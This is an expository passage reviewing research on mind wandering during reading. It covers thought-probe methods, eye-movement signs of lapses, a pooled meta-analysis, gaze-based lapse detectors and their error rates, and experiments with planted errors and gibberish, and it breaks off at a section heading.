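Researchers have never settled on a standard probe. In a 2018 review of the method, Yana Weinstein counted nearly 70 variants. Some probes ask a yes-or-no question, as in the alcohol experiment. Others ask people to rate their focus or choose from a list of categories. The type of probe affects how people classify borderline thoughts. Farley gives the example of someone who notices a faint background buzzing. Asked whether their mind was on the task, they might decide that noticing the noise counts as mind wandering. If everyone reasoned this way, people in a noisy brain scanner would hardly ever report being on task.

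Changing the answers that a probe offers does not always change the overall rate of reported mind wandering. Seli and colleagues compared two earlier experiments in which students pressed a key in time with 900 tones, one every 1.3 seconds, and answered 18 probes. In one, 80 students chose between on task, tuned out and zoned out. In the other, 166 students chose between on task, mind wandering intentionally and mind wandering unintentionally. Students reported mind wandering at 64 per cent of the probes in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second, a difference that was not significant. People seem to decide whether they were on task in much the same way, whichever kinds of mind wandering the probe distinguishes.

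These rates are far higher than the 12 to 20 per cent for readers of *War and Peace*, partly because pressing a key to a metronome is dull and partly because the metronome experiments had no key for reporting lapses. Their probes therefore caught lapses that people had noticed as well as those they had not. In the reading experiments, people could press a key to report a lapse as soon as they noticed it, so the probes missed many of the lapses people were aware of. A probe rate of 20 per cent therefore implies more mind wandering in an experiment with such a key than in one without it.

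In *How few and far between?* (2013), Paul Seli and others varied the interval between probes in the metronome task and found that people were more likely to report mind wandering when probes were further apart. Frequent probes may keep pulling people back to the task, in which case the reported rate depends partly on how often people are probed. With long texts, probing every minute may prevent some of the lapses the experiment is meant to measure, while probing every ten minutes will yield too few answers to say much about any one reader.

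In a broader comparison in 2021, Michael Kane and colleagues had more than 1,000 students each answer one of four types of probe during two tasks. Some probes asked what students had been thinking about, some asked whether they had let their minds wander on purpose, and some asked them to rate how far their minds had wandered. Only some findings held up across all four types. Kane and colleagues provisionally recommended asking people what they were thinking about. Ericsson and Simon's account also suggests that people can answer this kind of question best.

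## What the eyes do during mindless reading

A thought probe interrupts the reader and gives information about only one moment. An eye tracker, a camera that records where the eye points hundreds of times a second, can follow a reader for hours without interrupting them. If people's eyes moved in a recognisable way during lapses, researchers could tell from the recordings when each lapse began and ended.

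To find out whether the eyes move differently during mindless reading, psychologists usually track people's eye movements as they read and interrupt them to ask whether their minds were wandering. They then compare the recordings from just before each "yes" with those from just before each "no". The recordings don't depend on the reader's memory, but sorting them does, so a wrong answer puts a stretch of normal reading among the lapses, or the reverse.

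### Four students and a whole novel

Reichle and colleagues first tried this on a small scale and found that people's minds wandered less than usual in front of an eye tracker, apparently because the equipment was new to them and the experimenter kept stopping to recalibrate it. So they had four University of Pittsburgh students read all 50 chapters of *Sense and Sensibility* over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions each, with their chins and foreheads on supports. As in the alcohol experiment, the students reported lapses both by pressing a key and by answering probes, which came at the same intervals.

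Altogether the students caught themselves 90 times and said yes to 53 of 606 probes. One student pressed the key 36 times and said yes to only 8 probes, while another pressed it 8 times and said yes to 20. The second student may have been slower to notice lapses, or may have had longer ones.

Reichle and colleagues then looked back over the 2.5, 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds before each report. They stopped at 120 seconds because that was the shortest possible gap between interruptions. In the four longest windows, first-fixation duration, gaze duration and total viewing time were all longer before a self-caught lapse than before students answered "no". The results were less consistent before probe-caught lapses. Gaze durations were reliably longer in the 30-second and 120-second windows, and total viewing times in the 30-second and 60-second windows. Because the difference appeared a minute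 or two before the report, Reichle and colleagues concluded that lapses can last that long.

During normal reading, students looked longer at long and rare words, as usual, in every time window analyzed. In the five seconds before students caught their own minds wandering, neither the length nor the frequency of a word had a detectable effect on how long they looked at it. Their eyes seemed to move on whether or not they had processed the word.

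This second result is less secure than the first. The students said no to 553 probes, so there were far more data on normal reading than on lapses, and an effect of the same size could be statistically significant for normal reading but not for lapses. In the windows of 30 seconds and longer, the estimated effect of word frequency on gaze duration was somewhat larger before probe-caught lapses than during normal reading. Any evidence here that lapses weaken the influence of words on the eyes comes from the last few seconds before the probe. Reichle and colleagues could not tell whether a student's mind had wandered throughout a window or only intermittently, and any spells of normal reading in the longer windows would dilute the effect.

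The most striking changes came in the last 2.5 seconds before a student pressed the key. The students fixated fewer words, looked back less and looked more often at places without text. Reichle and colleagues suggested two explanations. Becoming aware of a lapse might itself take up attention and disturb the eyes, or the odd eye movements might be what makes readers notice the lapse. If the second is right, people could learn to watch for their eyes slowing down or leaving the text. Another possibility is that the students were looking down to find the "Z" key, since Reichle and colleagues mention that they often looked towards the keyboard when they responded.

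The study had only four readers, so any of these results could be peculiar to them. It also tested seven measures in six windows, which makes 42 comparisons before counting the follow-up tests, and a few would probably come out significant by chance. Still, it was the first study to show that eye movements could reveal mind wandering, and it made longer fixations the best-known sign.

### Blinks and sentences

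In the same year, Smilek, Carriere and Cheyne reported a different sign: readers blinked more often when their minds were wandering. They had people read two passages of Bill Bryson's *A Short History of Nearly Everything*, probed them 20 times and examined the five seconds before each probe. HealthDay's *When Your Mind Wanders, You Blink More* (2010) gives the researchers' explanation that a blink is a physical barrier to the outside world. On this account, blinking more would be a crude way of shutting out the text, and would support the idea that the mind protects a daydream from interruption.

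The readers also made fewer fixations, but their fixations were no longer than usual, which conflicts with Reichle and colleagues' results. More conflicting results soon followed. In *Mind wandering in sentence reading*, Foulsham, Farley and Kingstone (2013) used 120 separate sentences instead of continuous prose, and 48 of them contained a word chosen to be either common or rare. Probes always followed one of these 48, so every reader's lapses could be compared on the same material. When their minds wandered, the readers took longer over a sentence and made more and longer fixations, and the difference between common and rare words shrank.

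Smilek and colleagues found fewer fixations during lapses, while Foulsham and colleagues found more. The conflict may partly come from how they counted. Smilek and colleagues counted fixations in a five-second window, so a reader who spends some of that time blinking has less time for fixations. Foulsham and colleagues counted over a whole sentence, however long it took, so a reader who slows down can easily make more. Reading a single sentence also makes different demands from reading a chapter, because there is no story to lose track of.

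Blinks proved no more consistent. Frank and colleagues had people read five chapters of *War and Peace* and also found more blinking during lapses, but only in about half of their participants, and they advised against using blinks as a marker. Some researchers have since measured how long each blink lasts. *Blink durations reflect mind wandering during reading* reports that people's blinks lasted longer when they read less engaging texts on a similar topic. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers varied how engaging the text was and inferred the mind wandering. *Extracting blinks from continuous eye-tracking data in a mind wandering paradigm* reports a similar result across three kinds of task. It also reports that researchers describe how they identify blinks inconsistently, and that some methods risk counting recording noise as blinks.

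### A larger test in German

Steindorf and Rummel (2019), in *Do your eyes give you away?*, reviewed five of these experiments, including the ones above, and found little agreement about which measures changed or in which direction. None included more than 29 young adults in its analysis. Steindorf and Rummel therefore registered a plan in advance, tested 122 people and checked every measure that had been significant in at least one of the five.

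Their participants read a shortened German version of two chapters of Oliver Sacks's *Musicophilia*, with no more than seven lines on a page. The text included ten target sentences. Five contained a common word, such as the German for "brain", and five contained a rare one, such as the German for "frontal lobe". When a reader's eyes reached the first words of the sentence after a target, the eye tracker triggered a probe. This combined the advantages of the earlier designs, since everyone was judged on the same sentences but read them as part of a continuous text.

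At each probe, readers reported whether they were thinking about the text, something related to it, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts at about 18 per cent of probes and related thoughts at 32 per cent. Steindorf and Rummel left the related thoughts out of their main analysis because researchers disagree about whether they count as lapses. They also dropped 15 people whose recordings were lost or mostly unusable, leaving 107.

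| Average for a target sentence | Thinking about the text | Mind wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 9.53 seconds | 9.95 seconds |
| Number of fixations | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| First-fixation duration on a word | 198 ms | 206 ms |
| Blinks | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Regressions to earlier words | 3.17 | 3.16 |

The first three measures predicted mind wandering, even after Steindorf and Rummel accounted for lapses becoming more common as the session went on. Blinks and regressions did not predict it, and neither did regressions within a word, which Uzzaman and Joordens (2011), in *The eyes know what you are thinking*, had found to be rarer and shorter during lapses. Steindorf and Rummel acknowledge that some of their words may have been too small on the screen for their equipment to detect movements within them.

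These readers slowed down, as Reichle's students had, but not by much. Their first fixations were 7 milliseconds longer on average, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of more than 30 milliseconds. Of the six tests, only the one for the number of fixations would remain significant after the strictest common correction for multiple testing. Steindorf and Rummel found that word frequency had a significantly weaker effect during lapses only on the number of fixations on the target word. Its effects on gaze duration and total viewing time were also weaker, but those differences could have been due to chance.

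Steindorf and Rummel also planned a check on whether the eye measures were valid. They told some readers that the comprehension test afterwards would be hard and others that it would be easy, expecting the first group's minds to wander less. If both the reported lapses and the eye movements had differed between the groups as expected, each measure would have supported the other. The readers believed what they were told, but neither measure differed, so the check was uninformative.

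### Sixteen datasets together

Mézière and colleagues pooled small experiments that had produced conflicting results. They searched four databases in September 2023 and ended up with 16 datasets from 19 articles, one of them from their own laboratory. They compared reading during lapses with reading outside them on every measure that at least three datasets contained.

The effect size for each measure is roughly the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the data. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher when people were attending to the text, and a negative number means it was higher when their minds were wandering. If the 95 per cent interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

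| Measure | Datasets | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words skipped | 7 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.07 |
| Fixations per word | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Average fixation duration | 6 | −0.41 | −0.92 to 0.11 |
| First-fixation duration | 6 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Gaze duration | 8 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Total viewing time per word | 7 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reading time for the passage | 3 | −0.23 | −0.52 to 0.06 |
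| Fixations in the passage | 6 | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.23 |
| Length of eye movements | 6 | 0.24 | −0.11 to 0.60 |
| Regressions between words | 5 | −0.15 | −0.46 to 0.16 |
| Blinks | 7 | 0.01 | −0.21 to 0.23 |

The only reliable differences were that people skipped more words during lapses and made fewer fixations on each word. Longer fixations and extra blinks, the two signs that had attracted the most attention in 2010, were not reliable.

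The word-level measures provide the strongest evidence against longer fixations. The gaze duration estimate draws on more datasets than any other in the table, and its interval is narrow enough to rule out even a medium-sized increase. For average fixation duration, which pools every fixation in a stretch of text, the estimate suggests longer fixations, but the interval is so wide that the true difference could be large or nil. Mézière and colleagues think they may have had too few datasets to detect a difference.

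Average fixations may get longer while gaze durations do not because the two results come from different groups of experiments, which used different texts, readers and equipment, and not because the measures themselves differ. Only one dataset, Mézière and colleagues' own, contributed to both rows of the table.

The pooled analysis also left out self-caught lapses, before which Reichle and colleagues had found the clearest lengthening of fixations, because too few researchers had recorded them for Mézière and colleagues to include. Fixations may still get longer during the lapses that readers go on to notice, perhaps because slower eye movements help them notice. But the pooled data undermine the use of longer fixations as a general sign of mind wandering, including the lapses that readers miss.

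The largest number in the table, the effect of 0.90 for fixations per word, is also one of the least reliable. It comes from four datasets whose results disagree. Mézière and colleagues estimated the heterogeneity at 89 per cent, meaning that most of the variation between the results is not due to chance.

Only one of the four, again their own, identified lapses by asking readers. Schad and colleagues inferred them from errors that readers overlooked. The other two came from Nguyen and colleagues, who studied schoolchildren and had expert raters judge from pictures of the children's eye movements whether they were reading mindlessly. A rater who sees that a child fixated few words in a line is likely to call it mindless reading. The low number of fixations per word is then partly a result of how the raters sorted the data, and would appear even if the child had been paying attention.

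The total number of fixations in the passage gives another reason for doubt. Someone who makes far fewer fixations on each word should also make fewer overall, but the table shows almost no difference in the total. Again, the two rows share only one dataset.

The effect on skipping is smaller, at 0.24, but more reliable. It comes from seven datasets that agree better with one another (heterogeneity is 39 per cent), although they include the same two experiments with schoolchildren. The effect is still small and describes a tendency across many lapses, so a single skipped word does not show that a reader's mind was elsewhere. Researchers who train software to detect lapses have to combine many such weak signs.

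Across the datasets, researchers also analysed different amounts of reading before a probe, from a couple of seconds to a whole passage. Where an article gave several windows, Mézière and colleagues averaged them. Suppose a reader takes 30 seconds over a paragraph and drifts off for the last 10. If the whole paragraph is analysed, two-thirds of the "mindless" recording is normal reading, and the difference between the two states looks about a third of its true size. Long windows could therefore have hidden real differences in some measures.

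### Words that readers skip and don't go back to

Skilled readers skip many short, predictable words and still understand the text, so researchers cannot tell what has gone wrong from increased skipping alone. But the eye can also overshoot and land beyond a word the reader needed. An attentive reader usually notices and makes a corrective regression, a quick jump back to the missed word.

Mézière and colleagues studied word skipping in 56 Finnish speakers who spent about two hours reading paragraphs from a novel by Siri Hustvedt. After 30 of the paragraphs, the readers rated on a four-point scale how focused their thoughts were on the text. They skipped short and common words more often than long and rare ones, whether or not their minds were wandering. This difference was smaller when their minds wandered, and the extra words they skipped were mostly long and rare ones, which attentive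 readers are least able to identify without looking at them.

Readers also went back less when their minds were wandering. If they skipped a word of ten letters or more at first, they were more likely to leave it unread. There was no clear difference for words of about five letters, since readers skipped very short words more than three-quarters of the time whether or not their minds were wandering. The evidence that readers made fewer immediate jumps back when their minds wandered is weaker, because the difference was clear only for words of 15 letters, which are uncommon even in Finnish, though less so than in English.

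An attentive reader whose eyes overshoot "lamp" in a sentence about a doctor putting out a lamp goes back to the word, but a reader whose mind is wandering carries on. This would explain why mind-wandering readers skip more words even if their eyes make no more errors. It would also explain how a small eye movement error could lead to a gap in understanding.

Mézière and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. The 56 readers were also one of the datasets in the pooled analysis, so the follow-up helps explain the result for skipping but does not confirm it independently. There is better evidence that word length and frequency have a weaker influence on the eyes during mindless reading, because several groups have found this in some form, using different texts and languages. Foulsham and colleagues found it in reading times for chosen words, Steindorf and Rummel in the number of fixations,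 and Mézière and colleagues in skipping. They don't agree about which measure shows it best, but this weaker influence may be a more dependable sign of a lapse in attention than the speed of the eyes.

### Why rows of z's are a poor substitute

Before researchers tracked people's eyes during real lapses, they used text with its letters replaced by z's, which keeps the spaces and word lengths but leaves nothing to understand. People tend to fixate longer on these strings than on real text. Reichle and colleagues cited this result when they predicted that fixations would lengthen during lapses, so they expected the best-known sign of mind wandering partly because of the studies with z's.

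Scanning strings of z's imitates mindless reading, but it can't show how much of the text a wandering reader still processes, which is the most important question. One of the best clues is the influence of word frequency on eye movements. In real lapses this influence usually shrinks without vanishing, which suggests that some readers still recognise some words, or that their attention comes and goes. Strings of z's have no word frequency, so the influence always vanishes, and researchers can't use them to tell whether a wandering reader processes words weakly or not at all.

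Pretending to read z's is also quite different from daydreaming, and people doing it may be concentrating hard on moving their eyes convincingly. Nothing in the task draws their attention inwards, and they never drift from reading into not reading, which is the change researchers hope to detect. Their minds could wander as they scan the z's, but the experimenter couldn't tell from the z's alone. Mézière and colleagues excluded such experiments from their pooled analysis because the experiments did not investigate mind wandering.

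In *Mindless Reading and Eye Movements*, Schad (2012) tried a closer imitation by having people read real words in random order. Shuffled text keeps word frequency but removes the sentence, so it resembles a weak lapse in which the reader recognises words without connecting them. Schad found that the properties of words influenced the eyes less than in normal reading. But people's attention also narrowed more sharply when a word was difficult, which one would not expect if they had stopped caring about the words. Shuffled text is useful for studying reading without sentence meaning, but the people reading it are still trying. To catch readers who are not, Schad used errors planted in ordinary stories.

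## Detecting lapses from gaze and reading time

No single eye movement is enough to identify a lapse, so researchers have written software that combines many signs. A reliable detector would let them measure mind wandering without interrupting readers. It could also prompt readers when their attention drifts. *Zone out no more*, by D'Mello, Mills and colleagues, describes a program designed to do this.

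### How to build a detector

Researchers start with the same kind of recordings as in the experiments on eye movements and take a window of a few seconds before each probe or key press. They describe each window with numbers called features, such as the average length of a fixation. They then train a classifier, a program that finds combinations of features that separate the windows labelled as lapses from the rest, and test it on readers whose recordings were not used in training.

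Faber, Bixler and D'Mello (2017), in *An automated behavioral measure of mind wandering during computerized reading*, followed these steps with 132 students at two American universities. The students read part of an 1890 science book about soap bubbles on 57 screens of about 100 words each, and pressed a key whenever they noticed themselves zoning out. Each window ended three seconds before the key press, because students were probably looking at the keyboard by then. On screens without a report, Faber and colleagues placed the window as if the student had pressed the key after 16.7 seconds, the average time of a real report.

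Faber and colleagues computed 62 features per window, none of which depended on which word the student was looking at. Word-level features need very precise recordings and had done little to improve earlier detectors. The best classifier used 24 of the features and relied on small differences between lapses and normal reading. The median fixation lasted 223 milliseconds in lapses and 216 in normal reading, and 93.9 per cent of eye movements were roughly horizontal in lapses, against 95.5 per cent otherwise. The researchers tested each version of the detector by training it on 131 students and applying it to the one left out, repeating this for every student.

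### How to read the scores

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 windows, and readers' minds were wandering in 300 of them. The detector flags 70 per cent of the lapses (its sensitivity) and leaves 70 per cent of the normal windows unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Normal reading | 210 | 490 | 700 |

Half of the detector's 420 alarms are false. It wrongly flags only 30 per cent of normal windows, but 700 of the 1,000 windows are normal, so it raises 210 false alarms along with 210 correct ones. If readers lapsed in only 100 windows, the same detector would raise 70 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so about four in five would be wrong.

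In the table, accuracy (the share of all windows classified correctly) is 70 per cent. A program that never raised an alarm would also be right 700 times out of 1,000, so an accuracy figure means little without the figure that chance would give.

Many researchers report other measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 50 per cent. The F1 score is an average of precision and sensitivity that stays low if either is low. Here it is 58 per cent, but it also needs to be compared with a baseline, since a program that flagged every window would score 46 per cent. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lapse a higher score than a randomly chosen normal window. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

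A detector that is poor at identifying single lapses can still be useful for comparing people. With the error rates above, it would flag 38 per cent of windows for a reader whose mind wandered 20 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent for one whose mind wandered 40 per cent of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, but the detector still ranks the two readers correctly, as long as its error rates are the same for both.

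### Detectors that use laboratory eye trackers

Bixler and D'Mello (2014), in *Toward Fully Automated Person-Independent Detection of Mind Wandering*, used gaze and information about the reading context to predict how people would answer probes. Their detector was 72 per cent accurate for end-of-page probes, where chance was 62 per cent, and 59 per cent accurate for mid-page probes, where chance was 50 per cent. The gain over chance was only about 10 points in both cases, although accuracy was much higher for end-of-page probes.

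Mézière and colleagues list two later results from the same pair. The detector in *Automatic Gaze-Based Detection of Mind Wandering* (2015) reached 74 per cent, and those in *Automatic gaze-based user-independent detection of mind wandering during computerized reading* (2016) reached 60 to 72 per cent. The 74 per cent is hard to compare with the others. Faber and colleagues, two of whom had built that detector, say its test data contained an artificial mix of lapses and normal reading, whereas they kept the natural mix in their own test data.

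The best version had an AUROC of 0.64, so it ranked a lapse above a normal window about 64% of the time. It was chosen from 1,170 versions by its score on this same test, which makes the figure too high, though probably only slightly, because 17 versions scored above 0.63.

Faber and colleagues wanted to estimate how often each student's mind wandered, since they thought no detector could yet identify single lapses accurately enough for psychological research. But in 44 per cent of cases the recording was too short or too patchy to classify. They assigned these cases a probability of mind wandering based on why the data were missing. For instance, students had reported a lapse on 56 per cent of the screens with too little reading time, compared with 20 per cent of the screens that could be classified.

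With the gaps filled, the estimates correlated with comprehension at −0.37, compared with −0.21 for the students' own reports. Estimates from the classified screens alone correlated at only −0.13, which was not significant. Much of the detector's ability to predict comprehension therefore came from screens with little usable gaze data. This makes sense because someone who leaves a 100-word screen within four seconds has not read it, whether or not their mind was wandering.

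Filling the gaps also raised the correlation with students' reports from 0.21 to 0.40, but part of that gain may be circular. A student who pressed the key six seconds into a screen left only three seconds of data before the cut-off, so the report could make the screen too short to classify. The link with comprehension has some independent support from an earlier version, which D'Mello and others ran on 104 new readers. Its estimates correlated with two sets of comprehension questions at about −0.3.

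### Webcams and newer detectors

Laboratory eye trackers are expensive, so some researchers estimate gaze from an ordinary webcam. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, including two with gaze estimated from webcams. Hutt and colleagues recorded one while people followed a 40-minute story at home, and Jaiyeola and colleagues recorded the other while people read at home. A third dataset, from Bosch and D'Mello, contained videos of readers' faces in a laboratory.

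On Jaiyeola's data, the model with the best F1 score (53 per cent) caught 90 per cent of lapses. Its precision was 37 per cent, and lapses made up 38 per cent of the dataset, so the windows it flagged were no more likely to contain lapses than windows picked at random. If the test readers lapsed as often as the rest, flagging every window would have given an F1 score of about 55 per cent. By the measure of chance that Bodonhelyi and colleagues use, however, the model clearly beats chance.

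The newest dataset for reading, *ROAMM* (2026), contains 50 hours of eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from 44 people reading full articles. Readers mark the words where they believe each lapse began and ended, which gives more detailed labels than answers to probes, and the researchers match those words to the gaze recording. According to the project description, *Reading Observed at Mindless Moments (ROAMM)*, this method came from noticing that people who reread after getting lost are implicitly marking where their attention drifted. Combining brain and eye signals improved detection, but the best AUROC for unseen readers was only 0.61.

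| Source | Signal | People | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faber and colleagues | Laboratory eye tracker | 132 | 0.64 |
| *ROAMM* | Eye tracker and EEG | 44 | 0.61 |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues, Hutt's data | Webcam gaze at home | 47 | 0.62 |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues, Jaiyeola's data | Webcam gaze at home | 111 | 0.51 |
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues, Bosch and D'Mello's data | Video of the face | 94 | 0.60 |

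The texts and labels differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Bodonhelyi and colleagues also tested each model on only a tenth of the people in a dataset, or about five people for Hutt's data. Still, results have not clearly improved on 0.64 in nearly a decade, despite better models and added brain recordings.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching teaching videos. Their classifier's F1 score rose from 66 to 77 per cent when it used the seconds after a report of mind wandering instead of the seconds before. They suggest that people behave distinctively when they return to the material. However, the windows of normal viewing apparently did not follow a report, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise someone who had just pressed a key. Such a detector would also identify a lapse too late to prevent it.

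### Word-by-word reading times

Franklin, Smallwood and Schooler (2011), in *Catching the mind in flight*, detected lapses from reading times alone. Students read a 5,000-word version of a Sherlock Holmes story one word at a time, pressing the space bar to see the next word. In an earlier pilot study, attentive readers slowed down for long, unfamiliar or many-syllable words. Readers whose minds were wandering slowed down less for these words and read faster overall.

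To look for this pattern, the program rated each word's difficulty from 0 to 1 according to its length, syllables and familiarity, and averaged the ratings over ten words. When the average passed 0.45 (the story's overall average was 0.30), the program compared the reader's time per word over the last ten words with their usual time so far. It predicted a lapse if they had taken less than 55 per cent of their usual time, and attentive reading if they had taken between 130 and 175 per cent. For a reader who usually spent 300 milliseconds on a word, that meant under 165 milliseconds for a lapse and 390 to 525 for attentive reading.

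A probe then asked the reader to rate their focus on a five-point scale. With the middle rating excluded, the program was right 72 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent expected by chance. Another 21 students read the story without probes, and those with more predicted lapses understood less of it (correlation of −0.54). This second result is valuable because the probes could not have caused it.

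The 72 per cent figure applies only to moments when a reader was unusually fast or slow in a hard passage, not to every moment in the story. The analysis used about 11 such moments per reader. Some fast readers may have been hurrying to finish, which would harm comprehension whether or not they were daydreaming.

The direction of the effect also differs from that found by Reichle and colleagues, whose readers looked at words for longer during lapses. Franklin and colleagues suggest that pressing a key for every word may become automatic, as it does in the sustained attention to response task. If so, a rule based on fast key presses would need changing to work on ordinary pages.

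A similar method works in a task of that kind. Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers*, interrupted 58 people whenever their last three responses were unusually fast or slow. After fast responses, people remembered less of what they had just seen. They also reported more mind wandering, once the researchers adjusted for their tendency to present themselves well.

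### Reading aloud

People's minds can wander more when they read aloud than when they read silently, even though they have to pronounce every word. In *Thinking one thing, saying another*, Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues (2013) gave the same Holmes story to 74 students, one sentence at a time. Half read it aloud and half silently. The students reading aloud said their minds were wandering at 32 per cent of probes, compared with 21 per cent for the silent readers.

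The two groups understood the story about equally well, although those reading aloud took longer over each sentence. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have helped comprehension and the extra lapses may have cancelled the benefit. They also suggest that reading aloud may cause more lapses because speaking occupies the inner voice people usually use to notice that their minds have wandered.

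During lapses, students read slightly louder and varied their volume less, while their pitch did not change. Volume also varied less in sentences about which students later answered a question wrongly. To test whether people could hear the difference, Franklin and colleagues had 26 listeners judge recordings of two students who had each reported mind wandering half the time. The listeners were right 52.7 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Software might do better, but the differences in volume are averages, and Franklin and colleagues did not test whether volume could identify single lapses in new readers.

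### Labels, new readers and privacy

All these detectors are trained on people's reports of their own attention. Faber and colleagues used self-caught lapses, so any lapse a student didn't notice was labeled as normal reading, and correctly detecting it counted as an error. Low scores may therefore reflect bad labels as well as bad detectors, and nobody can tell how much each contributes. Shelat and colleagues found another flaw in the labels, since response speed matched reports of mind wandering less closely among people who claimed more socially desirable traits.

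Detectors also work much less well on people they were not trained on. In one EEG study of people watching videos, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 when tested on the same people who had supplied its training data. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used the same recordings but tested on new people, and their best AUROC was 0.59. A classifier tested on the people it was trained on can score well by learning one person's habits, such as frequent blinking in someone who also reports many lapses.

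A new text or task causes similar problems. Faber and colleagues tested their models on a single book, and they write that researchers must retrain them for each kind of material. Retraining means collecting more reports, the work a detector was supposed to save. In *Crossed Eyes* (2021), Bixler and D'Mello instead tried to adapt existing models to new data, partly because collecting data is expensive.

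Bodonhelyi and colleagues warn that, outside the laboratory, current detectors would frustrate people with unnecessary interruptions. In the example above, half of the alarms would interrupt people who were paying attention, even though the error rates are lower than those of most of the real detectors.

A detector must also record people continuously, including while they are reading normally. Bodonhelyi and colleagues point out that video of the face and bodily signals can reveal a person's identity, health or emotions. They recommend federated learning, in which the recordings stay on each person's own device and only updates to the model leave it. They consider its performance comparable to ordinary training, but on Hutt's webcam data the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.56, halfway to the chance level of 0.5. Federated learning protects only the raw recordings. An employer or school that received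 the detector's output would still have a record of when each person's attention seemed to lapse, and many of the entries would be wrong.

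## Whether drifting readers notice planted errors and gibberish

Researchers can also test whether people are following a story by altering it at chosen points so that it stops making sense. They ask readers to press a key when they notice something wrong, and record who reads on and how far. A reader who is following the story should stop at a sentence about buying hamsters for the bathroom, but one who is thinking about a phone call may read past it.

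Thought probes, and the detectors trained on them, depend on people judging their own attention correctly. With a text that contains planted errors or gibberish, people only have to judge whether it makes sense. But people who expect errors may read more carefully than usual.

### Reading on through gibberish

In a 2007 experiment, Schooler, Smallwood, McSpadden and Reichle had people read a text that switched to gibberish. They made the gibberish by reordering nouns or pronouns, so "he put the kettle on the stove" might become "he put the stove on the kettle". Every word is familiar and the grammar is correct, so readers will notice the problem only if they work out what the sentence means.

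In *Missing the Joke*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2019) discuss the experiment as an example of self-paced reading, in which people see one word at a time and cannot look back. They report that mind-wandering readers were likely to keep reading without noticing the change. In a review of the costs and benefits of mind wandering, Mooneyham and Schooler (2013) likewise report that failing to detect gibberish was associated with probe-caught lapses. They take this as a sign that during lapses people fail to build propositions, the simple claims that a sentence makes, such as what was put where. Without these, a reader has nothing to add to the situation model.

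Both accounts are second-hand. Mooneyham and Schooler cite the experiment through *Counting the cost of an absent mind* (2007), by Smallwood, Fishman and Schooler, and Zhang and colleagues rely on Smallwood's 2011 review. Neither account gives the number of readers or how long they took to notice the gibberish, so they support a link between lapses and missed gibberish but not an estimate of its size. The direction of the link is also uncertain, since mind wandering could make people miss the gibberish, but reading meaningless text could also cause their minds to wander.

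### Fifty stories with 48 errors

Schad and colleagues planted several kinds of error in a much longer text. Thirty German high school students, aged 17 to 20, read 50 stories adapted from elementary school textbooks. The stories totaled about 17,500 words on 216 pages and took the students an average of two and three-quarter hours to read.

To encourage mind wandering, the researchers advertised the experiment as "relaxed reading" and seated the students in an easy chair with a headrest and footstool. An eye tracker and a dimmed screen hung in front of them on an adjustable arm. The stories were easy, so a student who missed an error was unlikely to be struggling with the prose.

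Each student read a text with 48 errors, about one every four and a half pages. Another 14 sentences at similar points had no errors and were used for comparison. The students saw examples of the errors beforehand and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed one. A press counted as a detection if it came after the error and before the next page. The kind of error at each point varied between students, so the researchers could compare different errors in the same place.

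| Error | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Replaced a word with an invented one | "The wall was begrothed from big worked stones" |
| Syntactic | Moved a word to the wrong place | "The wall worked was made from big stones" |
| Semantic | Contradicted common knowledge | "He always thinks of buying new hamsters for the bathroom at school" |
| Discourse | Made neighbouring sentences contradict each other | A boy welcomes the guests, but in the next sentence he never welcomes them |
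| Gibberish | Reordered nouns or pronouns | "On all classmates, he congratulates his birthdays and the teacher" |

A student can catch "begrothed" just by trying to recognise the word, but has to understand and compare two sentences to catch the discourse error.

The first 25 stories contained only semantic, discourse and gibberish errors, because Schad and colleagues did not want students to look for odd words instead of following the story. In the second 25, they added lexical and syntactic errors and dropped discourse errors.

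### Measuring sensitivity

The students missed 39 per cent of the errors in the first half and 44 per cent in the second. A student who pressed the space bar after every sentence would miss none, so Schad and colleagues also counted false alarms, which are presses after error-free sentences. The false alarm rate fell from 7 per cent in the first half to 3 per cent in the second.

Sensitivity, written d′, combines the two rates. Each rate is converted to a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and the false-alarm position is subtracted from the detection position:

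d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A d′ of zero means that people press as often after normal sentences as after errors. In the first half, the students detected 61 per cent of errors, which corresponds to a point 0.28 standard deviations above the middle of a normal curve. Their false-alarm rate of 7 per cent corresponds to a point 1.48 standard deviations below the middle. The distance between the two points is d′, which is about 1.76 for the first half and 2.03 for the second. Schad and colleagues' statistical model, which also allowed for differences between students and between texts, gave 1.90 and 2.15, which did not differ significantly. The students missed more errors in the second half mainly because they had become more reluctant to press.

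Sensitivity differed between kinds of error and was lowest for gibberish in both halves. In the first half, it was highest for semantic errors, 0.80 lower for discourse errors and another 0.31 lower for gibberish. In the second half, it was highest for lexical errors (invented words) and 0.46 lower for syntactic errors. It was about the same for semantic errors as for syntactic ones, and another 0.54 lower for gibberish.

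### Weak and deep lapses

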